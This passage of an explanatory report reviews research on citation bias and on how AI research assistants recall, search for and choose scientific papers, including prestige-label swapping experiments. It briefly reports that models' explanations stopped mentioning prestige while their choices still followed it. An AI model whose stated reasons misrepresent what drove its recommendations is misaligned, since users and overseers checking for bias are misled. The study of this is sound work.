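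The study's main weakness is that it covers one claim, which Greenberg chose for its importance to patients and not at random, so it can't show how common the pattern is. Classifying citations also takes judgement, and a colleague checked only 17% of the papers. At least one other case looks similar. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies cited each other heavily, but an article that questioned whether the surgery works received only two citations.

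All of this can happen without dishonesty. Greenberg notes that many authors may not have known about the contrary data, since no review mentioned them. People also forget findings that don't fit. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop recalls giving talks on the genetics of language disorders that cited three twin studies with similar results. For a year or two she left out a fourth with very different results, even though she had worked with the people who ran it.

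Which side had the majority in this case also depends on which documents are counted. Most of the ten papers with experimental data took the contrary side, but only a tiny minority of all the documents an assistant might retrieve did.

### Citations and replication

Replication is a broader test of reliability. It means repeating a study with new data to see whether the result holds up. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals. Between them, three large projects had tried to replicate a finding from each paper. By the end of 2019, the papers that replicated had on average 153 fewer citations than those that did not, a gap of about 16 a year.

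The gap did not close after the failures became public. In a sample of later citations to the failed papers, only 12% acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, and interesting results attract citations. They point out that experts who bet on the outcomes beforehand predicted them well, so reviewers could presumably have had the same doubts. They could not test this explanation because they had no data on rejected papers.

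The main criticism is of the yes-or-no measure of replication. In a blog post that borrows the paper's title, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), Carol Ting objects that the analysis seems to treat every non-significant replication as proof of a false positive, which the psychology project had warned against. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a much larger project, which tried to replicate findings from 164 papers. The success rate was 49% by the usual test of statistical significance, but it ranged from 29% to 75% depending on which of 13 definitions of success was used.

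The citation gap also depends on the sample. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that the gap is small and not significant in the psychology project alone. In *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, Dougherty and Horne (2022) analyzed 190 replication attempts, mostly in psychology, of which 80 succeeded. Their data were about 13 times more probable if citations were unrelated to replication success than if they were related. They also checked 45,144 articles for statistical mistakes. Articles with an error that changed whether a result counted as significant averaged 52 citations, compared with 47 for the rest, but citations did not predict the error rate after the analysis controlled for factors such as field and year. The study was exploratory, and its replications were not a representative sample of psychology.

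The safest interpretation is that a high citation count is almost no help in predicting whether a finding in these fields will replicate. Fewer and less consistent results support the stronger claim that unreliable papers attract more citations.

Newer work has not found a better shortcut for judging reliability. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, from the same programme as the 2026 replications, found that predictions by people and machines correlated only modestly with replicability (median 0.23). That weakens the argument that reviewers could easily have spotted the studies that failed to replicate. Measures of whether a result could be repeated had a median correlation of 0.08 with other possible signs of credibility.

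Many highly cited papers have no suitable replication, so we can't use one to check whether their citation counts reflect reliability. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited clinical studies and found a suitable replication for only 24.

Papers are cited less after a failed replication, but the change is slow. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared citations of 228 papers after a failed replication with the number expected from their earlier trend. The average fell from about 24 a year to 21, a decline of 14%, and the effect grew with time. Other events, such as general criticism of a research area, could have caused part of the decline.

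Even a real decline of this size would hardly affect a ranking by total citations, because totals never go down. A paper with 300 citations when its replication failed would have about 404 five years later, instead of 420.

### Why novel papers gain citations late

A ranking could also favour or neglect original work. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) studied research articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. It counted a paper as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. About 11% of the papers made at least one new pairing.

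Highly novel papers were more likely than others to reach the top 1% by citations in the long run, but less likely to do so in the first few years. Their citation counts also varied more, so a novel paper had both a better chance of great success and a greater risk of failure. The extra citations came mostly from other fields, and the papers tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors, meaning fewer citations per article. A ranker that used early citations or the journal's standing would therefore push down some of the papers that later proved most influential.

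The study's main weakness is that it measures novelty by unusual combinations of cited journals. This method can miss a startling theorem in a paper that cites only the usual journals, and can count a routine study as novel because it cites an odd combination. It may partly capture interdisciplinary work, which could gain citations more slowly simply because its readers are scattered. The study also judges success by citations, so it shows that early counts predict later ones poorly, but not that later counts identify the best ideas.

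### Attention in large fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argued that when too many papers appear in a field each year, readers can't give unfamiliar ideas enough attention and fall back on well-known papers as common reference points.

In electrical and electronic engineering, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published about 100,000. In larger fields, the list of most cited papers also changed less from year to year, and new papers were less likely to ever join it.

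These are correlations, and large fields differ from small ones in other ways. Most fields have also grown over time, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from changes in how scientists publish and cite. A stable list of top papers need not mean stagnation, because scientists can cite a standard method for decades while using it to make new discoveries. Chu and Evans also found that new papers in large fields scored lower on "disruption", a measure of how often later papers cite a work without citing its references. Longer reference lists can lower that score even if the research is just as original.

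If readers rely on famous papers partly because they can't read everything, an AI assistant could either reduce or reinforce that reliance. It can process far more papers than a person, so it has less need to rely on the famous ones. But if it ranks papers by citations, it will still favor them, even when it could process the others.

### The earlier dispute over online journals

Search technology faced a similar accusation when journals moved online. *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), by the sociologist James Evans, who later co-authored the study of large fields, used a database of 34 million articles. As more of a journal's issues came online, scientists cited newer articles and fewer distinct ones, and a larger share of citations went to a few articles. Evans suggested that browsing printed volumes had exposed people to work they weren't looking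 for, while searching and following links led them quickly to the prevailing opinion.

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault disputed this in *The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007* (2009). They measured how many papers received at least one citation, how many papers accounted for 20%, 50% or 80% of citations, and how concentrated citations were overall. All three measures showed citations spreading across more papers. A team at Google Scholar also found evidence against the claim about newer articles. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2014) reported that 36% of citations in 2013 went to articles at least ten years old, and that this share had grown since 1990. Google had an obvious interest in the result, but it fits the idea that search makes old papers easier to find.

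Evans and the critics partly answered different questions. Evans estimated what happened as particular journals became available online, while the critics measured the trend across science. Online access could have narrowed citing while something else, such as longer reference lists, broadened it more. The critics' result rules out the claim that science as a whole narrowed after journals went online. It is harder to say what would have happened without the internet, and studies of AI use and the breadth of science face the same problem.

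The 2009 result and the findings on large fields can both be true, although they also seem to conflict. Larivière and colleagues counted only the citations that papers received in their first two or five years, while Chu and Evans included citations to papers of any age. Citations could become more evenly spread among recent papers while old classics receive a larger share of the total.

### What a ranker gains and loses

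Citation counts are nearly useless for new findings, and even after three years, many papers have too few citations to compare meaningfully. Dividing citations by a paper's age would help, but it would still undervalue novel papers that gain recognition late.

Favoring highly cited papers gives a ranker some protection against first reports that later prove wrong. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* compared 156 studies with later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The meta-analyses confirmed 34% of the initial studies and 56% of the follow-ups. Newspapers may pick unusually surprising results, so these rates might not apply to research in general. Still, they suggest that a first report warrants less confidence than an established finding, which is a reason to describe it cautiously but not to omit it.

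Minority findings do not necessarily have low citation counts. In the earlier example, 45 studies link evening screen use to poor sleep and five find no link. If each study cites ten others in the group, and all of them cite both sides in proportion to their numbers, every study receives about ten citations. If the 45 instead cited the five at only a fifth of that rate, the five would receive about three citations each and the others about eleven. Ranking by these counts would disadvantage the smaller side twice, because it has fewer papers and each of them ranks lower. Citation counts would improve the ranking somewhat if the five were large trials that readers recognised as better and cited more, but the replication studies give little reason to rely on that.

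Ranking by citations helps an assistant find dissenting papers that researchers took seriously enough to answer. A paper that drew many rebuttals has a high citation count, since a contrasting citation, one that disputes the cited work, adds as much to the count as a supportive one. But the ranking hides dissenting papers that everyone ignored, as happened with beta amyloid. A failed replication is at a similar disadvantage against the famous study it contradicts, because the original has had years longer to collect citations and still gets most of the new ones it would have received without the replication.

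## Experiments on how assistants recall and find new or little-known papers

An assistant can miss a new or little-known paper before it has any candidates to choose from. The language model may not recall the paper, it may write a search query that leads to other papers, or the search engine may fail to match the paper to a good query. Researchers need different experiments for each cause. To measure memory alone, they test the assistant with search switched off. To study the queries, they trace where the words came from. To study the search engine, they send the same queries to several search methods and compare the results.

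### References from memory

*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first careful tests of how a model recalls papers from memory. The researchers gave GPT-4 the author names, conference, abstract and introduction of each of 166 machine-learning papers from four leading conferences, with numbers in place of the citations, and asked it to supply a reference for each number. All 166 papers had appeared online after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not simply repeat their reference lists.

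About 64% of GPT-4's references were real papers. Their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the human authors' references. Part of this gap could be an artefact, because a model is more likely to get a reference right when the paper is famous, and the team could count citations only for papers that exist. When the team compared the real suggestions with only the human references they replaced, the gap was still 1,257 citations. It also persisted among papers from the same period and after controlling for publication venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

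The same group then extended the test to all fields of science in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025). They sampled 10,000 papers published in highly ranked journals between 1999 and 2021. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked it to suggest as many references as the paper contained, 274,951 in total. About 43% of the suggestions matched a real paper, though the matching rules were strict and probably missed some real ones.

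Of GPT-4o's suggestions that were real papers, about 90% were among the 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%. The human authors cited papers from the top 1% less than half as often. Differences between fields or years can't explain this gap, because each paper was ranked only against others from its own field and year. The team also compared GPT-4o's real suggestions for each article with an equal number of the article's own references, keeping only the most cited ones. Although this strongly favoured the human lists, GPT-4o's suggestions still had more citations.

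The main comparisons did not control for journal, and GPT-4o also favored the most prestigious journals, so journal reputation may explain some of the gap. Journal reputation did not explain the gap in the earlier test by Algaba and colleagues, but that test covered only machine learning.

GPT-4o's suggestions were generally on the right subject. Their titles were about as close in meaning to the article as those of its real references, even though fewer than 9% of the suggestions appeared in the article's own list. But 29% of the suggested papers that exist were suggested for more than one article. Human reference lists also overlap, so not all of this repetition is due to the model. Still, the result shows how a tool can give each user sensible references while sending many users to the same papers.

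Neither study measured the papers' quality. GPT-4o's more famous suggestions might have been better than the ones they replaced, though the replication studies give little reason to assume so.

Memory was especially poor for new work. The newest papers were under-represented among GPT-4o's real suggestions. Its suggestions overall were newer on average than the human references because it invented so many recent papers.

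Later models show much the same preference for popular papers. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six popular models write replacements for the citations in 1,746 papers on language processing. The models cited popular and older papers more than the human authors did, and the difference was largest where the authors were contrasting the cited work with their own. The models also cited people further from the authors' network of collaborators. Similarly, GPT-4o had cited an article's authors less often than those authors cited themselves. Models have no colleagues to favour, so they can introduce researchers to unfamiliar names even though they cite famous papers more often.

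The models' reference lists differ from human ones in more than citation counts. Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, repeated the 10,000-paper test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which named at least one real paper for about 99% of the articles, compared with 92% for GPT-4o. They then trained classifiers to tell each model's lists from human ones. For GPT-4o, a classifier that used the pattern of citations among the listed papers was 61% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. One that used the meaning of the titles was 83% accurate for GPT-4o and 77% for Claude. The models' lists therefore differ consistently from human ones in content, but these results don't show whether the models leave out new or unusual topics.

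### Ten models compared

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten small and mid-sized models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The median verified reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model. Naser compares this with medians of 50 to 100 for the fields as a whole.

The difference is large, but it is weak evidence of popularity bias. One prompt asked for "the most important and influential papers" on a topic and the other for the most significant recent advances. The papers in a good answer to either prompt would have far more citations than a typical paper. Naser also doesn't explain where the field medians come from.

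The totals also seem to include prompts that didn't test memory. The models invented 74% of references when asked for recent work and 55% when asked for foundational work, but only 42% overall. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the total must include other prompts, probably those in which the models picked papers from a list that Naser supplied.

Comparisons within the audit are more informative, because the models all received the same prompts. Every one of them invented more references when asked for recent work. Newer models were not consistently less drawn to famous papers, as two pairs from the same developers show:

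| Model | Invented references | Median citations of real references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 743 |
| GPT-5-mini (newer) | 11% | 1,036 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 49% | 743 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (newer) | 57% | 362 |

In both pairs, the more accurate model cited more famous papers, though two pairs are too few to establish a pattern. One possible reason is that famous papers appeared most often in the training data, so a model that cites papers only when its confidence is high will mostly cite famous ones.

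Naser recommends keeping only the titles that several models name, but this filter has the same problem. Titles that only one model named were real 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that three or more models named. The filter would therefore remove most of the invented titles, but it would probably also remove real but obscure papers that only one model named.

### Incremental and disruptive work

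A model could also favour work that builds on existing research over work that breaks with it. In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three models to recommend 50 papers in each of four areas of AI. They compared the answers with their own lists of 50 important papers per area, compiled from citation counts and expert judgement. They dropped one model, GLM, from the detailed comparison because too few of its suggestions were usable. In machine learning and language processing, the papers suggested by GPT-4o and Claude scored lower than the listed papers on disruption, the citation measure that Chu and Evans used for large fields. There was no clear difference in deep learning or reinforcement learning.

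This is weak evidence that models prefer incremental work. The team treated any suggestion with fewer than 100 citations as false, which excluded all the little-known papers from the comparison. The human lists included some of the most celebrated papers in each area, which may be unusually disruptive. A model's recommendations could therefore be less disruptive than those lists but more disruptive than what researchers ordinarily read. The results on citations are also inconsistent. The abstract reports a preference for highly cited papers, but the models' picks had fewer citations on average than the papers on the human lists, and the team rejected its hypothesis that models favour higher counts.

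### What search changes

The evidence about memory would matter less if search filled the gaps in what a model can recall. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search switched on. They gave each model the title and first author of a paper and asked for its BibTeX record, which lists details such as authors, journal, year and page numbers in a standard format. The 931 papers came from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Some were highly cited, some were several years old with few citations, and some were from 2025 or 2026.

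The models got 83.6% of the details right, but accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models relied heavily on memory even when they could search.

In one check, Rao and Callison-Burch found that GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from about 60% for those published in 2025 to 35% for those published in 2026. The model's training knowledge ended in October 2024, before any of these papers were published, so memory can't explain the drop. They attribute it to search engines not yet having indexed the newest papers. The gap between popular and recent papers therefore probably reflects both weaker memory and poorer search results, and the test can't show how much each contributes.

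The test also measures whether models write correct bibliographic records, not which papers they choose, since the researchers had already named the paper. An assistant could score well while citing the same twenty classics every time, or lose points for wrong page numbers after finding a new trial and describing it accurately. Ordinary software can fix many of the errors. When the models revised their records against those fetched by a lookup program, the share with no mistakes rose from 51% to 78%.

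### Where an agent's queries come from

Memory can also shape the search query. Suppose a deep research agent has to explain why people who use phones at night sleep badly. If it remembers that light from screens may suppress melatonin, a hormone involved in sleep, it might search for "screen light melatonin". It would find plenty of papers, but might never find one arguing that people reach for their phones because they already can't sleep, even if a different query would have returned it.

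*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined how often agents search in this way. The researchers began with BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that people normally need to browse the web to answer. Without any tools, one model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then gave several models a search tool and traced the key information in each query to its first appearance. More than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a document it had found. This proportion rose above 60% in later rounds, when the agents had more documents to draw on. When a search returned a document that supported the correct answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

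A query that starts from the model's reasoning can lead to a paper that no earlier document mentioned, just as a human researcher's hunch can. The risk is that such queries draw on the same memory that favours famous work. In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues tested models on a dataset of 100,000 physicists and found that recognition of a scientist correlated strongly with measures such as citations. An agent that searched for experts by name would therefore tend to start with the most cited ones.

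In another test, *LiveBrowseComp* left the search tool in place but removed every document that supported the right answer. The models' average score fell to 6.2%, below the 26.1% they scored without search. The researchers take this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm their guesses. But the agents often abandoned a correct guess when the search didn't support it, which suggests that they trusted the search results over their memory. A scientific assistant would often be right to drop a claim that has no supporting document. The origins of the agents' queries are better evidence of dependence on memory.

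The researchers also wrote 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, eleven models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on the older questions. Individual models dropped by 14 to 36 points.

People using web search solved 30% of the older questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. The new questions were therefore no harder for a searcher who didn't already know the answers, and the necessary pages were online. This makes the result better evidence of dependence on memory than the gap in bibliographic accuracy, which missing pages could partly explain.

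The test is still indirect evidence about science, because its questions concerned subjects such as films, sport, news and software flaws, and each had one short answer, while a literature review requires weighing many papers. The facts were also both new and obscure, so the test can't show which property caused more trouble. The result also applies less to Asta, which only paraphrases the user's question.

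### Why search engines miss rare names and new terms

Even a neutral query can fail if the search engine handles unusual words badly. Embedding search summarises a whole passage in one list of numbers, which can lose fine distinctions. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), an embedding often captures the type of thing a question is about, such as a place, but fails to distinguish one place from similar ones. A newly coined term is even harder to represent because it never appeared in training, so the network has to build its meaning from fragments of the word and the surrounding text.

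In keyword search, rarity is an advantage. A common version of the BM25 formula gives each word this weight:

weight = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5))

*N* is the number of passages in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 285 million passages, the size of Asta's, a word found in one in ten passages has a weight of 2.3, while a word found in only ten passages has a weight of 17.1. If a user searches for that rarer word, those ten passages will probably rank at the top of the results.

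In 2021, Sciavolino and colleagues introduced EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people, places and other things described in Wikipedia. The embedding systems of the time did well on common names but were much less accurate on rare ones, and keyword search beat them on some types of question. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on subjects ranging from obscure to famous. Keyword search again did better than embedding systems on the rare subjects.

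Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, repeated the comparison with newer embedding models and added one they had trained on questions about rare subjects. The table gives their PopQA results as the percentage of questions whose answer appeared in the top ten passages.

| Search method | Rare subjects | Less common subjects | Common subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 62.6 | 46.2 | 53.8 |
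| Contriever (older embedding model) | 52.3 | 53.3 | 80.0 |
| NV-Embed (newer, larger embedding model) | 55.0 | 63.5 | 89.9 |
| RPDR (Contriever with extra training on rare subjects) | 74.5 | 76.8 | 81.3 |

NV-Embed was far better than Contriever on common subjects but only slightly better on rare ones, so progress in embeddings had mostly helped subjects that were already easy to find. But embedding models are not always at a disadvantage on rare subjects, since the best standard one did about as well as keyword search on EntityQuestions.

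Much of the weakness on rare subjects must come from training, so it may be fixable. RPDR searches by the distance between embeddings, and it beat keyword search on rare subjects by 12 points. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, by contrast, calls the weakness intrinsic to this kind of search. RPDR still had trouble with names that are unusual in form, such as "Ern Noskó". Its extra training questions also resembled the test questions in style, so a model trained this way might improve less on scientific papers.

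Embeddings can lose details even in very short texts, so long passages are not the only cause. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) searched image captions with short phrases and found that leading embedding models often missed people, things or events mentioned in the captions.

In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such failures are random. They sampled subjects from Wikipedia and searched for each one using related subjects as queries, such as an architectural style to find a church built in it. Each target was ranked against 799 unrelated subjects and counted as found if it placed in the top 50, about a 6% chance at random. A subject found for two of its ten related queries would score 0.2. Contriever averaged only about 0.11, although some newer models did much better.

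Taghavi and colleagues could partly predict a subject's score from its embedding alone, with correlations of about 0.64 to 0.78. The search therefore tends to miss the same subjects repeatedly, and asking a related question may not help. But the team didn't compare famous subjects with obscure ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the search favors famous ones.

These experiments isolate the search engine well, because every method receives the same queries and no language model writes them. They use Wikipedia and image captions, so the percentages may not carry over to scientific papers. But the problem could be at least as serious there, because papers are full of gene names, acronyms and newly coined terms.

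Asta's combination of the two methods offers some protection. Suppose a new paper coins a word for scrolling in bed, and a user searches for that word. The paper's best passage might have an embedding similarity of only 0.6 but a full keyword score of 1, for a combined score of 0.76. A general passage about phones and sleep, with an embedding similarity of 0.8 and a keyword score of 0.3, would score 0.60.

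Someone who has never heard the new word will search for "phone use at bedtime" instead. The new paper's keyword score might then fall to 0.2 and its combined score to 0.44, well below the general passage's score. Keyword search can't connect the old phrase with the new word, and the embedding model has to represent a word that wasn't in its training data. Including the familiar phrase in the paper's abstract could prevent much of this.

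## Experiments on which papers language models choose from a list

An assistant may find a paper and still leave it out, because the language model chooses among the papers the search returns. To study that choice alone, researchers skip the search and give the model a list of real papers, so its omissions can't be due to gaps in the search results.

Two experiments from 2026 had language models choose papers from a list. One gave papers false signs of prestige, and the models often changed their recommendations. The other hid every sign of prestige, and models from competing companies still passed over many of the same papers.

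### Swapping prestige between papers

Economists detect discrimination in hiring by sending employers matching CVs under different names. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to scientific papers. The researchers collected 1,250 computer science papers on 25 topics, wrote 250 research questions and paired each question with ten candidate papers, of which three were prominent, three moderately prominent, two obscure and two recent. They gave the model each paper's title, abstract, year, citation count and venue (the journal or conference that published it), along with the authors' institutions and h-indices. (An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) The model then recommended one paper.

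Each question came in three versions, with the same titles and abstracts in the same order. The original version showed each paper's real venue, citation count and author h-index. The swapped version exchanged these labels between prominent and obscure papers, and the boosted version inflated them for moderately prominent papers. In a question about sentiment analysis, for example, the swapped version exchanged the labels of a paper with 767 citations and a paper with 60. The boosted version raised a third paper's citations from 22 to 110 and the highest h-index among its authors from 4 to 77.

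Eight models answered every version under each of three instructions, which produced 17,898 usable responses. Swapping changed 39.2% of recommendations relative to the original version, and boosting changed 21.7%.

| Model | Changed by swapping | Changed by boosting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 33.2% | 14.0% |
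| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 41.9% | 35.4% |
| Mistral | 49.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 51.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.2% | 35.2% |

GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, the three leading commercial models in the test, changed their recommendations least under swapping. The other five are small models that anyone can download, and most date from 2024 or earlier. The team also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, which changed 37.6% of its recommendations under swapping, so capability probably matters more than whether a model is private. Newer models may be less affected by swapping, but three are too few to establish a trend.

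Some recommendations would have changed anyway, because language models choose their words partly at random. The team used each model's default settings and ran each version once. When Selvam and Ghosh (2026) repeated identical prompts with GPT-5.4 in *CITECHOICE*, 15% of the model's decisions about whether to cite a document changed. Random variation may explain many of the changes in the boosted version, but even if it explained all of them, swapping would still have changed another 17.5% of recommendations.

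The best evidence that labels matter is that recommendations shifted from prominent papers to obscure ones after the labels were swapped. Prominent papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of recommendations in the original version, perhaps because they answered the questions better. After the swap, they received only 32.5% with the same abstracts, while the obscure papers' share rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. Random variation would not consistently favour papers that had gained better labels.

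### Two awkward results

Jinadu and colleagues also combined each paper's labels into a prestige score from 0 to 1. If models follow prestige, most changes in their choices should be to a paper with a higher score. When the labels were swapped, only 40.9% were. The team attributes this to the swap scrambling prestige across the whole list, which scatters the changes.

This is hard to reconcile with the shares of recommendations. The prominent papers' share fell by 19.6 points while 39.2% of recommendations changed, so at least half of the changes were switches away from those papers. Many of those papers now had weak labels, and switching away from a paper with a weak label should usually count as moving up. The results would be consistent if the calculation compared the new choice's altered score with the old choice's original score, because switching away from a paper with an original score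 of 0.9 would then almost always count as moving down.

Boosting produced the opposite pattern. Of the recommendations that changed, 68.2% moved to a paper with a higher score, which Jinadu and colleagues regard as direct evidence of attraction to prestige. But models chose the boosted papers only 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% by chance, and the share of all moderately prominent papers rose only from 20.8% to 22.8%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose boosted papers slightly less often than chance. The suspected mismatch in scoring would also help explain the 68.2%, because an inflated score easily exceeds the original score of the previous choice.

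The number of boosted papers is also unclear. The discussion of the results mentions one per list, but a chance rate of 25.6% implies two or three among ten candidates. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that labels affect choices than that inflating a paper's labels gets it recommended. A boosted paper still competes with three prominent ones, whereas swapping also takes prestige away from the strongest competitors.

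### Which signs of prestige matter

The weights in the prestige score came from a pilot with three small models. The models were shown ten entries with the same title and abstract, which differed only in their labels and position in the list. Venue received a weight of 0.35, citations 0.14 and the authors' institutions 0.03. Two measures of the authors' h-indices received 0.29 and 0.19, for a combined weight of 0.48, which is more than the venue's.

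These weights are only a rough guide. The pilot's statistical model scored 0.033 on a scale where 0 means the labels did not help predict choices and 1 means they predicted them perfectly. The ranking of the labels was stable across the three small models, but larger models might rank them differently.

If venue matters more than citations, models are more likely to overlook some new findings than others. A trial published last week in a famous journal has no citations but already has the journal's name, while a new preprint, which authors post online before any journal accepts it, has neither. The scoring system put preprints in its lowest venue tier. Counting only citations would miss this prestige bias.

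Other experiments confirm that a source's name can sway a model. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models pairs of equivalent papers labelled with different venues. The models preferred venues with more highly cited papers, but the topic mattered. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers. Some of this is sensible, since a medical journal's name is weak evidence of the quality of work on computer vision. The models' preferences among venues were less extreme than their preferences among news outlets.

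*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models' choices are not just random variation. The researchers let twelve models search the live web and looked at which websites they preferred. In the scholarly part of the study, they took pairs of results that met the same requirements and swapped the websites' names and addresses. Models were 8.8 to 21.4 percentage points more likely to choose a result when it carried the preferred website's name and address. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and used settings meant to give the same answer every time, so position and chance are unlikely explanations. However, the study tested preferences for websites rather than journals, and a preferred site may host both famous and obscure papers.

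The preference for certain sources could outweigh relevance. The team compared pairs of results in which only one met an extra requirement, and pooled the findings from shopping, hotel and scholarly searches. When the worse result came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source, the model typically chose the worse one 68% of the time. With the sources reversed, it did so 2% of the time. An avoided source usually hurt a good result more than a preferred source helped a weak one, which may be part of why swapping labels had more effect than boosting them.

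Training can create such preferences. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose between products from invented shops. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose its products 70% to 75% of the time even when both options were equally good. When each shop had the better product half the time, the preference did not appear. A model could learn to rely on a journal's name in the same way, if the better papers in its training usually came from that journal.

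Even names without a reputation can affect which papers a model chooses. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026), an earlier test with older models, changed only the authors' names on candidate references for 660 articles in 22 fields. GPT-4o favoured papers with male names when the list contained more of one gender than the other. Most models favoured whichever gender was in the majority, especially in longer lists, but none showed a significant preference when the list was evenly split.

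### Telling models to ignore prestige

The 39.2% rate for swapping combines results from three instructions, one neutral and two meant to reduce the bias. The mild one was to judge technical contribution, methods and relevance, and not to consider the authors' fame, institutions, h-indices or citation counts. The strong one was also to ignore venues and judge only the abstract.

Under the neutral instruction, swapping changed 44.2% of recommendations. The strong instruction cut this by 12.9 points to 31.4%, and the rate fell in every model. The mild instruction cut it by only 2.3 points, which could be chance. In the three leading commercial models, the rate rose by 2.4 to 4.8 points under the mild instruction. This increase was statistically significant for the three models combined, but not for any one of them.

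One possible reason is that the mild instruction left out venues, the label with the largest weight in the pilot. A model that disregards citations as instructed may rely more on the journal's name. The strong instruction was both more emphatic and more complete, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

Prestige bias accounts for only part of the remaining 31.4%. The strong instruction barely affected the boosted version, where the rate of change fell from 21.8% to 21.0%. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that instructions don't protect models from inflated prestige. But most changes in the boosted version may have been random, in which case no instruction about prestige could prevent them. If the boosted rate is a rough measure of random variation, the strong instruction reduced the extra changes under swapping by roughly half, from about 22 points to about 10.

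A model's explanations do not reliably show whether an instruction has worked. Under the strong instruction, the share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell from 31.6% to 7.6%, while the share of recommendations that changed fell much less. GPT-5.4 mentioned prestige in only 8.3% of its explanations. A researcher who checked an assistant for bias by reading its explanations could therefore wrongly conclude that it no longer used prestige, when the main change was that it mentioned prestige less often.

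Khan and colleagues also found that telling models to disregard sources had little effect. Song and colleagues took the more direct approach of removing websites' names and addresses. This weakened the models' preferences, but some remained because the results also differed in content.

### How layout shifts citation credit

Documents can still look different to a model when their labels are hidden, because their text can be laid out in different ways. Selvam and Ghosh tested layout with everyday web questions, such as questions about passport rules. They had a GPT-5.4 agent search the web and write answers, then identified 113 pairs of documents in which both came from the same search and supported the same fact. They kept the record of each search fixed except for one change and had the model write the final answer again.

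In one comparison, a document appeared either as continuous prose or with headings, short paragraphs, and lists or tables. The structured version received about half a citation more per answer than the prose version, which averaged 2.7. The total number of citations per answer did not rise, and the competing document in the pair lost almost none, so any loss was probably spread across other sources. The chance that the document would be cited at all rose by 4.5 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 10.4. Structure therefore seems to increase citations to a document that the model already cites, but it is unclear whether it helps an otherwise uncited document get cited.

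The two versions also differed somewhat in wording. When Selvam and Ghosh kept every word and only made each sentence a list item, the effect was positive overall but reversed in the subset of questions they repeated. Tidying a document's format is thus not a reliable way to get it cited.

The study also shows that a simple comparison can overstate the effect of search position. GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of a search and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. But moving the same document above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points, and did not change it in a separate set of 56 pairs. Most of the original gap probably came from differences between the documents, since search engines put relevant pages first.

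### A shared preference without any labels

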